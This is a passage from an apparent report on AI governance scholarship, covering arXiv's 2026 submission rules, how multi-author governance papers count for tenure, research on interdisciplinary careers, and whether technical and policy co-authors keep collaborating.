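arXiv has kept growing under the rule. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. The September submissions produced almost 9,000 support requests. These totals cover all subjects and don't show how many surveys arXiv turned away. Elazar and Antoniak had asked for data on submissions that never appeared but did not get it, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly moderators apply the rule. Governance proposals still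 come out as preprints, including the 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing and the self-described position paper by Goemans and colleagues.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what an AI wrote. According to 404 Media, the evidence could be invented references or remarks the model left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors can post only papers that have passed peer review.

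arXiv's policy makes every author fully responsible for the whole paper, which is awkward for megapapers and hard to reconcile with the non-endorsement notes on large governance papers. The blogger luispedro pointed out that some papers have two or three authors who all know the text well, while others have 20 or 30, several of whom were never active at the same time. If arXiv applied the ban to all the authors, an invented reference in the section on chips could shut out an antitrust lawyer who had never read that section, so organisers should check every reference themselves before they post.

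On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three in process at once. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) objected that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much research people do.

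The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted. The limit could be a nuisance for an institute where one person uploads everybody's work. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, according to Avasthi, so someone who submits an unreviewed survey in the hope of a lenient moderator risks wasting half of that month's allowance.

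### Where else to post

Most of the alternatives are quicker than arXiv now is for surveys and position papers, but engineers are less likely to come across a paper there. Several of the alternatives provide a DOI, a permanent identifier that can still lead to a paper after its web address has changed.

| Place | Speed | Permanence | Visibility to technical readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Months of peer review first | Permanent, with old versions kept | High |
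| SSRN | Usually days | Stable page and usually a DOI | Low, but high among lawyers and economists |
| Zenodo, a general repository run by CERN | Usually immediate | DOI and separate versions | Low without a link from elsewhere |
| University repository | Often immediate | DOI and long-term storage | Low without a link from elsewhere |
| Institute website | Immediate | Depends on the institute | Depends on its following |

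The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their surveys and position papers with it and get a DOI immediately. Reuel was at Stanford, so the survey of technical AI governance could probably have gone there in July 2024. A team without a Stanford author would need another university's repository, or Zenodo, which is open to anyone.

Some new servers are less restrictive than arXiv. *Review Articles Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets, 2026) mentions one that welcomes papers written and reviewed by AI. That server would be a poor choice for a governance proposal, which depends on readers' trust in the people who signed it.

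How much a team loses by staying off arXiv depends on its readers. A legislator's staff will open a PDF on an institute's website, and *Frontier AI Regulation* was also on the websites of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The loss is greater for a survey of open problems, which is meant to get machine learning researchers and cryptographers working on those problems. Many of them follow arXiv's daily listings, and few look at SSRN.

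For most governance papers, the best plan is to publish on an institute's website and put the same file in a repository that gives it a DOI, so officials can cite it from the first day. The team can submit it to a journal or conference at the same time and post it on arXiv once it is accepted. Until then, its engineers will have to tell their colleagues about the paper themselves.

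## How joint papers count in a career

Universities, think tanks and AI companies look for different evidence of good work. Publishing on an institute's website, for example, is a good way to reach officials but does little to help a researcher get tenure (a permanent university post). These employers also hire and promote people individually, so anyone judging a co-author of a governance paper with many authors has to decide whether that kind of publication counts and how much credit to give one person.

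### What each employer rewards

In computing, a paper at a selective conference usually counts most. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, describe conferences as the field's main place to publish and say some accept fewer than 20% of papers. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, companies and laboratories. They also want evaluators to recognise software, datasets, early releases of research and law briefs.

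These are only recommendations, and a committee with members from other departments may still expect journal articles. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes several authorities who support counting papers from selective conferences in computer science.

Law schools count articles when deciding tenure and promotion, and they require only a few. At the University of Oregon, a law professor normally needs two published articles and a third well under way for tenure, and at least five in total to become a full professor. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock's *Publication requirements for promotion and tenure* requires law faculty to have one law review article or its equivalent for promotion to associate professor and three for full professor. With so few articles required, a candidate who spends a year on a report that doesn't qualify could end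 up a whole article short.

Lewis & Clark Law School's *Promotion and Tenure Reviews*, amended in 2025, has unusually detailed rules on joint work. A candidate for tenure needs the equivalent of two articles in law journals or in other disciplines' peer-reviewed journals. An earlier version mentioned only law journals, so it is now easier to count an article in a journal such as TMLR.

Joint work counts if candidates can identify the parts they wrote alone or, where the contributions can't be separated, show what they added. The school also asks co-authors for letters estimating the candidate's share. White papers, legal briefs and testimony to legislatures can supplement articles but not replace them.

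*Frontier AI Regulation* calls itself a white paper. A professor at Lewis & Clark who had signed it could probably have mentioned it in a tenure file, but would still have needed two articles. The professor would also have had difficulty proving their share of the work, because the author note doesn't identify who wrote which section and the school would have had 23 co-authors to ask.

Economics and political science departments mostly reward articles in the leading journals of their fields. Think tanks care more about whether officials read a paper and act on it. At an AI company, a joint governance paper may be part of the job for someone who works on policy, but a distraction for an engineer whose job is to train models.

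| Evaluator | Strongest evidence | Probable value of a 24-author white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science department | Papers at selective conferences | Low as a publication, higher as a sign of influence |
| Law school | Law review articles, often written alone | A supplement to the required articles |
| Economics or political science department | Articles in leading journals | Low |
| Think tank | Influence on officials | High |
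| AI company | Work that the company uses | High for policy staff, low for most engineers |

Only the first two rows draw on written criteria. The others are inferences from what these employers do.

The same paper can even count differently for one person. Anton Korinek, an economist and one of the six main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed both the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution as affiliations. An economics department would probably prefer a journal article, while a think tank such as Brookings exists partly to produce policy proposals.

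A small team can have the same problem. Cooper and Grimmelmann published their article on memorisation in a law review. That was standard for Grimmelmann, a law professor, but Cooper is a computer scientist, and law reviews are not among the venues that computing departments know best.

Technical authors also risk being seen as merely carrying out other people's ideas. Amato and colleagues ask evaluators to treat computing researchers on joint projects as equal partners who are "not just technical implementers". An engineer who designed a test for dangerous capabilities may have shaped the whole proposal, but an evaluator who sees a policy paper may assume that the engineer only ran code.

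### Dividing one paper among 24 authors

Researchers who study publication records have several ways to divide the credit for a joint paper. Full counting gives every author 1, as if each had written it alone. Fractional counting divides one paper equally, so each of 24 authors gets 1/24, or about 0.042. Harmonic counting also divides one paper, but gives more to people near the front of the list. With n authors, the one in position k gets:

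credit = (1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 24 authors, the sum in the second bracket is about 3.776. The first author gets 1 ÷ 3.776, or 0.265, and the last gets (1/24) ÷ 3.776, or 0.011.

Anderljung and colleagues listed their names in two alphabetical groups, so the last column of the table adds up the harmonic credit within each group and divides it equally among the group's members.

| Author | Position | Full | Fractional | Harmonic | Harmonic, shared within groups |
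|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | 1 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.265 | 0.108 |
| Jess Whittlestone | 6 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.108 |
| Shahar Avin | 7 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Kevin Wolf | 24 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

Harmonic counting gives Avin more than three times as much credit as Wolf, although alphabetical order alone determined their positions. It gives Anderljung six times as much as Whittlestone, who was also a main contributor. Leung, who moved from third to fourth place between versions, would have lost a quarter of her harmonic credit without doing any less work.

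Sharing the credit within groups removes these accidents, but it still gives each main contributor more than five times as much as each of the others. That ratio comes from the formula, not from measurement. The formula also fails for the survey by Reuel and Bucknall, who ordered their own names at random. With 33 authors, the first would get 0.245 of the credit and the second 0.122.

Full and fractional counting both give the main writers the same credit as someone who commented on a draft. Full counting also rewards people for collecting authorships, since signing ten 24-author papers would count as much as writing ten articles alone. Under fractional counting, the ten papers would count as 0.42 of an article, less than the 0.5 that Cooper and Grimmelmann would each get for their article. But fractional counting does little to discourage organisers from adding names, because a 25th author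 would reduce everyone else's share only from 0.042 to 0.040.

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) excludes papers with more than ten authors because each person's contribution might be too diluted. That rule would exclude every paper in this comparison except the two-author article.

A promotion committee doesn't have to use a formula. Lewis & Clark requests letters from co-authors, who also estimate each person's share but saw the work themselves. However, they may be generous to a friend or remember their own part best.

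### Research on interdisciplinary careers

Most research on this subject covers science in general. It usually measures how widely a person or project draws on different fields, rather than whether a paper has authors from different professions.

There is fairly strong evidence that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) studied all 18,476 proposals submitted to a national Australian grant scheme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose codes for their fields of research from a list of 1,238 and give each chosen code a percentage. The researchers used the codes and percentages to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very distant fields. According to their fitted curve, the chance of funding fell from about 20.5% at a score of 0 to 14.7%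 at 1.

The pattern held in nearly every field, and differences between universities did not explain it. But Bromham and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers undervalued good proposals they only half understood or the proposals were weaker on average. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so the result is no reason to avoid teamwork. A lawyer and an engineer who apply together for funding to study AI audits may still need reviewers from both fields.

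Interdisciplinary papers seem to do better or worse in journal peer review depending on what makes them interdisciplinary. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) describes a study of 128,950 submissions to 62 science and engineering journals. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of a paper's references went with an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points higher, while the same increase in the range of subjects in its title and abstract went with a rate 1.2 points lower. The second difference was smaller when the references were also diverse or the journal was explicitly interdisciplinary.

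These differences are small and come from physical science and engineering journals, but they suggest that a governance paper presented as covering both law and machine learning should cite both literatures properly. A submission with a title about liability and references only to machine learning would have the less successful combination.

Interdisciplinary work may also bring fewer publications but more attention. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) summarises a study of 854 scientists at American research centres with ties to industry and about 32,000 of their articles. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of interdisciplinarity went with about 7.7% fewer articles over a career and about 6.9% more citations. The same people also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the pattern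 does not just reflect who chooses interdisciplinary work.

Leahey attributes the lower output mainly to the work of planning, coordinating and doing the research, and less to getting it published. The same probably applies to AI governance, where a team may spend weeks agreeing on what "copy" or "unlearning" means before it can measure anything. A promotion committee that counts articles sees the lower output but not the work behind it.

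Results on hiring are more mixed. Zheng and colleagues followed 32,977 people who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and got tenure-track jobs at American universities. In the social sciences, a rise of 0.1 in the interdisciplinarity of someone's doctoral papers was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a job at a university in the top 5% for the field. In physics and engineering, the odds were 11.2% lower. There was no clear disadvantage in mathematics and computing as a whole, but there was one among people from the top PhD programmes who stayed in their own field.

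People who moved to a different field did not face the same disadvantage. A political scientist who writes about machine learning may therefore do better at a school of information than in a traditional political science department, though the study did not test that move. It also included only people who got tenure-track jobs, not those who were turned down everywhere.

In some fields, the more interdisciplinary recruits published more than their colleagues over ten years. This seems to conflict with the study Leahey described. Perhaps the people hired despite an unusual record were particularly good. The two studies also covered different people and periods, so neither settles what a governance researcher should expect.

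*How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments* compared the careers of 553 tenure-track economists at top-50 universities between 2000 and 2024 and found that interdisciplinary research had no significant effect on whether they got tenure. This is reassuring for someone who already has such a post and also publishes good economics. It does not show that a department would accept a white paper in place of a journal article.

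The most discouraging figures come from *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), which followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013. Half of the 1% with the most interdisciplinary early work had stopped publishing after about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

Berkes and colleagues counted a publishing career as over if someone published nothing for five years. By this measure, a successful career in AI governance can look like a failure. Someone who left a university to write AI rules for a government might publish nothing for five years and have far more influence than before. Company jobs in AI also make leaving academia less of a sacrifice than it might be in other fields. The studies are therefore a better guide for people who want tenure than for people who would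 be just as happy in a ministry, a think tank or a company.

### Early-career researchers

Changing fields can be a disadvantage even before a research career begins. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different field from the programme. An average change of field was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission, compared with an overall admission rate of 15.0%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale was associated with about the same difference.

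Among those who enrolled, an average change of field was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. People who had changed fields published about as much as the others, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to be exceptionally successful. A computer scientist who starts a doctorate in public policy can therefore expect it to take longer, but the difference at admission is too small to be a reason not to apply.

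A recommendation from someone in the new field may help. The estimated disadvantage in admissions was 74% smaller for applicants who had one, but this result was statistically significant only on two secondary measures of distance between fields, not on the main one. These applicants may also have been better prepared in ways their applications did not record.

The clearest benefit of writing with a senior partner from the other field is a credible reference in that field. A law professor who has spent a year on a paper with a computer science student can tell a law school what the student understands about law, which the student's own supervisor can't do convincingly. *SoK* (2025), an overview of computer science and law as a research field, notes that tenure cases are often harder to make in new and interdisciplinary fields. It suggests asking for letters from senior people who work across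 both fields, since they have experience writing them.

When a junior researcher writes with a famous partner, readers may credit the partner with the main ideas. The junior author can reduce this risk by leading the part in their own field. *Not real or too soft?* (2025), written by researchers who publish interdisciplinary work on software engineering, recommends that the lead author be an expert in the field of the conference or journal. If a team splits its project into a technical paper and a legal one, each author can lead a paper that their own field recognises.

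Leading a large survey has different advantages. By the end of their survey, Reuel and Bucknall probably knew the field well and knew many of the people in it. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) counts new frameworks as scholarly contributions, so a good taxonomy can help in a computing career. But a survey takes a long time, and a committee may ask what new result the survey's leader has produced. A doctoral student would be wise to lead no more than one survey and to publish at least one technical paper alongside it.

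Jonas Schuett is listed twentieth on *Frontier AI Regulation* and would get 0.013 of a paper under harmonic counting. On a CV, a place like that mainly shows that the organisers thought someone's help was worth having. It can be a good reward for a few days of comments, especially if it leads to a workshop invitation, but a poor one for months of drafting. A junior researcher whose work on a paper is growing should ask early to join the main contributors.

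Someone listed low on one paper can still lead a later one. Noam Kolt was listed nineteenth on *Frontier AI Regulation* and later became first author of *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. This does not show that the earlier paper helped him, because organisers tend to invite the sort of people who go on to lead projects anyway.

Some researchers in *Not real or too soft?* recommended becoming established before publishing interdisciplinary work. The advice is probably sound for someone who wants tenure in a traditional department, but it would keep many people out of AI governance when policymakers most need them. A doctoral student quoted by Berkes and colleagues described "dealing with the core problems of society" but also being "sorta' on the fringe of science".

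A temporary research post after the PhD gives people more time to build a record in both fields. In 2024, 33% of new assistant professors in computing had held one, compared with 15% in 2018. Amato and colleagues attribute the rise partly to universities' financial problems, so the increase is not a sign that departments have started to value broader training.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to put a statement of contributions in the tenure file, as Amato and colleagues suggest for interdisciplinary teams. For a large governance paper, the statement should describe the candidate's specific work in a sentence or two, such as "designed the compute threshold and drafted the section on its weaknesses". The organisers should agree on the wording when they publish, because by the time a candidate comes up for tenure several years later, people may have forgotten who wrote what or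 may no longer be on good terms.

Amato and colleagues also recommend that a department write down how it will judge someone whose field has different customs. It could state in advance, for example, whether a law professor's FAccT paper on AI counts as an article. They acknowledge that people who work across several fields may not become nationally prominent in any of them, and suggest looking instead for leadership across neighbouring communities. They would let researchers in companies and government laboratories write some of the promotion letters, which would help a governance researcher whose most expert readers work there.

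The University of Arizona's faculty senate decided in 1992 that promotion reviews should recognise interdisciplinary activities, according to the university's *Guidelines for Acknowledgment and Evaluation of Faculty Participation in Graduate Interdisciplinary Programs* (2026). But a university-wide policy may not change how colleagues vote. At Lewis & Clark Law School, for example, tenured faculty vote on each case before the dean and the president consider it. *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2025) draws on 59 interviews at a prestigious private university to examine how department members help keep existing tenure norms in place.

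Joint appointments place one person in two departments. Universities often make them through cluster hires, in which they recruit several people to work on a shared subject. A lawyer who also belongs to a computer science department has colleagues who can judge a technical paper, and students from both departments. But the lawyer may also have to attend both departments' meetings and satisfy different ideas of what a good publication is. Amato and colleagues warn that joint appointments can leave less time for the work that promotion committees reward.

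There is little evidence on whether any of these remedies works. Zheng and colleagues list hiring clusters and dual appointments among the topics that still need study. Until then, the safest course for a researcher who wants tenure is to ask the department, before joining a large paper, whether it will count.

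## Whether technical and policy co-authors keep working together

No published study appears to have followed pairs of technical and policy co-authors to see whether they write together again. Researchers studying the AI governance literature have mostly counted papers. For example, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) identified 510 documents on the kinds of AI system that the act names, and mapped them by topic, journal and country. Yamauchi and Katsurai came a little closer by building a network of companies and universities, with stronger links between those that published more papers together. But a company and a university can publish together for years while all the people involved change.

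The evidence on whether technical and policy co-authors keep working together is indirect. It comes from research on related questions, names that recur on governance papers, and a few partnerships whose history can be traced.

### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They use "safety research" to mean work on problems such as deceptive systems or losing control of very capable ones, and "ethics research" to mean work on present harms, such as those from biased or unaccountable systems.

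The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ICML, FAccT and AIES. It searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers and links any two who co-wrote one.

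The first measure was homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is the highest because a link between the groups counts against both of them but only once in the total. These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have joined one of each.

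Some of this homophily comes from the method. Authors were labelled by the keywords in their papers and linked by those same papers, so two people who write about fairness together both move towards the ethics label. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels at random, but this cannot rule out the effect, because shuffling also breaks the connection between authors and their papers. The two groups were also less separate than their names suggest, since 51% of the authors in the network matched terms from both lists.

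The second measure was how much the two groups depend on bridge authors. The shortest path between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher is the smallest chain of people linking them in which each person has written with the next. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these shortest paths.

Most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, because someone with hundreds of co-authors is on the shortest path between all kinds of people. The actual figure was about five percentage points higher, a statistically significant but modest difference. For the top 5% of authors, the difference was smaller still (88.1%, against 86.4% with shuffled labels).

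The third measure was the share of pairs connected by a chain of five links or fewer. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, the share was 16.9%, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random. The gap between the two groups is real by this measure, but such chains are only about a fifth rarer than chance would produce.

None of this measures cooperation between technical and policy researchers. If an engineer who works on preventing misuse writes a paper with another who measures racial bias, the paper connects safety and ethics, but both authors are technical. A paper on hiring discrimination by a lawyer and a computer scientist probably stays within ethics. The data also exclude journals, preprints, law reviews and policy reports, where most papers in this field appear. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development and the survey of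 technical AI governance would all be missing. Because the network combines six years of data, it also cannot show whether a particular pair resumed working together after a break.

Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. This rule would produce more mixed papers, but some teams would probably add a name just to qualify, and a legal scholar with a good argument and no technical partner could not submit a paper. It is also unclear how many of the new pairs would write a second paper.

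They also propose shared tests that check whether a model both resists misuse and treats different groups fairly. This may do more to keep people working together, because somebody has to update the tests as models change, which would give the people who built them a reason to keep meeting.

### Names that recur on large papers

The author lists of governance papers are more direct evidence, though crude. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues has 59 authors, who form 1,711 possible pairs. Seven of them also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023: Anderljung, Avin, Brundage, Hadfield, Hooker, Leung and O'Keefe. So 21 of the pairs, or 1.2%, appear on both papers.

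The table extends the count to the survey by Reuel and colleagues and the 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing. The last column estimates how many of the recurring pairs had one technical and one policy author. The estimate uses a rough classification by each person's main line of work, with Bengio, Bucknall, Casper, Hooker, Reuel, Trask and Weller classified as technical. Avin, Fist and Sastry could be classified either way, so some cells have two values.

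| Earlier paper | Later paper | Authors on both | Recurring pairs | Technical–policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 7 | 21 of 1,711 | 6 or 10 |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 6 of 1,711 | 3 |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 6 of 276 | 3 or 4 |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | 7 | 21 of 1,711 | 10 or 12 |
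| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | 6 of 276 | 0 |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | 7 | 21 of 528 | 12 |

Anderljung and Hooker are on the first three papers, and Anderljung is the only person on all four. Only Anderljung, Brundage, O'Keefe and Trager signed both the 2023 and the 2026 papers. All of them are policy authors, so their continued cooperation doesn't show whether technical and policy researchers keep working together. The survey and the auditing paper share a more mixed group, including technical authors Reuel and Casper and policy authors Trager and Lisa Soder.

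The 2026 survey on open-weight models by Casper and colleagues is more technical and shares fewer authors with the other papers. Three of its 22 authors were on the 2020 report (Bengio, Henderson and Seger), two were on the survey by Reuel and colleagues, and none were on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Of the 59 people who signed the 2020 report, 14 signed at least one of these four later papers. Of the 1,711 possible pairs among those 59 people, 46 (2.7%) signed a later paper together.

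These figures could not have been very high. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, who form 276 pairs, so even if all of them had come from the 2020 report, only 16% of the original pairs would have recurred. The number of recurring pairs also rises quickly with each returning author, and one more in 2023 would have raised it from 21 to 28.

Even a higher count would be weak evidence, because it covers five prominent papers, two of them led by Brundage, and organisers often invite people they already know. Shared employers also explain some of the repetition. Brundage, Hadfield and O'Keefe listed OpenAI in both 2020 and 2023, and Leung had joined them by 2023. Leung and Anderljung both listed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. Seven of the 21 recurring pairs listed a common employer on at least one of the two papers. Hooker's six pairs listed no common employer on either paper,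 so they are better evidence of a connection between separate organisations.

Most importantly, people can sign the same large paper without collaborating closely. A specialist on secure chips and a specialist on auditing may each have sent a section to the organisers and never spoken to each other. For this reason, two researchers who studied repeat collaboration at Stanford, whose results come below, left out any publication or grant with more than 15 faculty members. Leaving out governance papers with more than 15 authors would remove every paper in the table.

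A better study would start with small teams, record each author's training, and track the authors' publications for at least five years, covering law reviews and policy reports as well as conference papers. It would also need a comparison group of co-author pairs from the same field, because most scientific collaborations end quickly regardless of who takes part.

### How long scientific collaborations last

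*Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers* (Petersen, 2015) examined more than 166,000 collaborations of 473 biologists and physicists. In 60% to 80% of these, the first and last joint publications came out in the same year. Among collaborations that lasted longer, each scientist's average was typically four to six years, and about 1% lasted more than 15 to 20 years.

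A collaboration was most likely to end at roughly the average length of that scientist's collaborations, and less likely to end after that. Four to six years is about the length of a doctorate or a first academic job, so many collaborations may end because somebody moves. Governance projects often depend on similarly temporary positions, such as a fellowship at an institute or a job on a company's policy team.

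Nearly all the scientists also had a few "super ties", partners they published with far more often than their other collaborations would predict. Papers with such a partner received 17% more citations, after Petersen controlled for differences such as team size and career stage. This doesn't show that staying together made the papers better, because people also have good reason to stay with a partner whose work is good.

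*Ties That Last* (Dahlander and McFarland, 2013) examines why some pairs of researchers keep collaborating. The study used records of 3,052 Stanford faculty members from 1993 to 2007 and followed the collaborations of newly hired junior professors. Pairs who had published together did so again in about 23% of the later years observed.

The factors that helped start a collaboration differed from those that helped sustain it. The table shows odds ratios converted from the coefficients of the most demanding models, which control for stable differences between individuals. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high for pairs with the characteristic as for pairs without it.

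| What the pair had in common | First joint publication | Another joint publication |
|---|---|---|
| Same department | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Same research centre | 2.5 | No clear effect |
| Another collaborator | 2.8 | No clear effect |
| Highest degree in the same broad subject | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Universities set up research centres partly to connect departments, but at Stanford the centres seem to have introduced people without keeping them working together. A conference track that requires mixed teams of technical and policy researchers could easily have the same effect. A shared acquaintance also helped pairs start working together but not continue. Many pairs on large governance papers know each other through the organiser, so they may have little reason to continue once the organiser has moved on.

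The last row is more encouraging for lawyers and engineers. People with the same kind of degree were more likely to start publishing together but less likely to publish together again. The second result is not strong evidence, because it appeared only in the model that controlled for individual differences and did not appear for grant applications. Still, it does not support the idea that people with different training are bound to stop working together.

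Pairs who cited some of the same literature were more likely to keep working together, although the benefit shrank as the overlap grew. Pairs also lasted longer if they had more than one kind of connection, such as a joint grant application or a doctoral student they both advised. Each additional kind was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of another joint publication. Supervising a student together might therefore help a law professor and a computer scientist keep collaborating, but pairs who already get on well are also more likely to do that. How often a pair's joint work was cited made no clear difference to whether they continued.

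Chowdhary, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Team careers in science*, found a similar balance between common ground and variety. They searched more than 200 million papers and found 511,550 groups that had published together much more often than chance would predict. Nearly 45% of the pairs lasted at least five years, but this figure does not apply to new pairs because the search selected for persistent partnerships.

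Groups lasted longer when their members' fields overlapped more, and also when the group as a whole covered a wider range of subjects. These results are compatible because a lawyer and an engineer who each learn something about the other's subject have more in common and still cover both fields. By this reasoning, the time co-authors spend explaining legal and technical terms to each other also helps with later papers.

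Location mattered too. In 75.8% of the persistent groups, the members usually shared a university. Technical and policy authors often work for different kinds of organisation, so many of them lack this advantage.

Having worked together before may partly make up for distance. A 2008 study by Cummings and Kiesler, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators on interdisciplinary projects. Pairs who had already done a project together had a stronger working relationship, and distance and differences in discipline did less harm. Some of this must be selection, because pairs who had a bad first experience were less likely to start a second project. Even so, the result suggests that the first joint paper is the hardest and that a funder who pays for only one project may stop just before the partnership becomes easier.

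Past collaboration also predicts future collaboration more generally. *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks* found that two scientists' chance of writing together again rose roughly in proportion to the number of papers they had already co-written. Pairs who publish a lot would produce this pattern even if the earlier papers had no effect on the later ones. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) found that frequent co-authors were more likely to follow a scientist into a new topic. That could matter in AI governance, where a pair who wrote about compute thresholds in 2023 may need a different subject by 2026.

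### Partnerships with a visible history

Cooper, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, are the clearest example of a technical and a policy author who kept working together. After their 2025 experiments on memorised books, they worked with others on better ways to extract text and then wrote the 2026 legal article. The subject remained important to both of them because the experiments had left them a legal question to answer and lawsuits over it were still in progress.

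Soder's work with Reuel and Bucknall is a looser example. Soder, a policy author, contributed to their 2024 survey, and all three co-authored the 2026 auditing paper. Both papers have long author lists, though, so co-authorship doesn't show how closely the three worked together.

Brundage and O'Keefe have a longer history, although both are policy authors. They worked at OpenAI when they co-authored the 2020 and 2023 papers. They were co-authors again in 2026, when Brundage was at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and O'Keefe was at the Institute for Law and AI. Anderljung also co-authored all three papers and did not share a listed employer with Brundage on any of them.

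AVERI may be a more important result of this work than any repeat co-authorship. The 2020 report had recommended a task force to study third-party auditing. Six years later, Brundage and colleagues listed five authors, including Brundage and Cooper, as affiliated with AVERI, an institute devoted to the subject. An institute gives technical and policy researchers a common employer and a reason to see each other every week. The 2020 report did not necessarily lead to AVERI's creation, because interest in auditing AI companies had grown for many other reasons.

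These examples cannot show how often partnerships succeed, because partnerships are easier to find when the people involved keep publishing. A lawyer and an engineer who fell out after one paper would leave no public record of why they stopped, and neither would a pair who got on well but ran out of funding.

### Advice and changes of field

Co-authors can also stay in touch without writing another paper together. In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues thanked six people who had co-written the 2020 report: Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Paul Scharre and Helen Toner. Seven others returned as authors, so 13 of the original 59 had some part in the new paper.

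Advice can also come before co-authorship. Of the 35 people thanked in 2023, Ben Garfinkel, Lennart Heim and Irene Solaiman later co-wrote the survey by Reuel and colleagues, and Rishi Bommasani and Sastry later co-wrote the auditing paper. Sastry was an author in 2020, an adviser in 2023 and an author again in 2026, so author lists alone would show a gap of almost six years.

Acknowledgements do not show how much advice each person gave, or whether they gave it out of loyalty to a former co-author or in response to an organiser's general request for comments. They also leave out phone calls in which an engineer asks a lawyer whether an idea makes sense. Such a call may be more useful for policy work than another joint paper, because it can stop a bad proposal before anybody writes it down.

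A partnership can also end because one person has learned enough to work in the other's field. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, all technical researchers, wrote their 2025 paper on evidence in AI policy without a policy co-author. Bommasani, a computer scientist, became one of the two lead writers of California's report on frontier AI. Technical researchers can thus take on work that might once have needed a policy partner, though these four may or may not have learned about policy from earlier co-authors.

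| What happens after the first paper | Where it would appear | How a count of joint papers would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The pair write together again | Author lists | As a continuing partnership |
| One advises the other | Acknowledgements, if anywhere | As the end of the partnership |
| One moves into the other's field | Later papers without the partner | As the end of the partnership |
| They join or create the same institution | Affiliations and staff lists | As a continuing partnership only if they publish together |

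A low rate of repeat co-authorship could mean that technical and policy researchers found each other hard to work with, or that they learned what they needed and moved on. Interviews could distinguish between the two explanations. Moving on also has a drawback, because an engineer who now writes alone about law no longer has a lawyer reading every draft.
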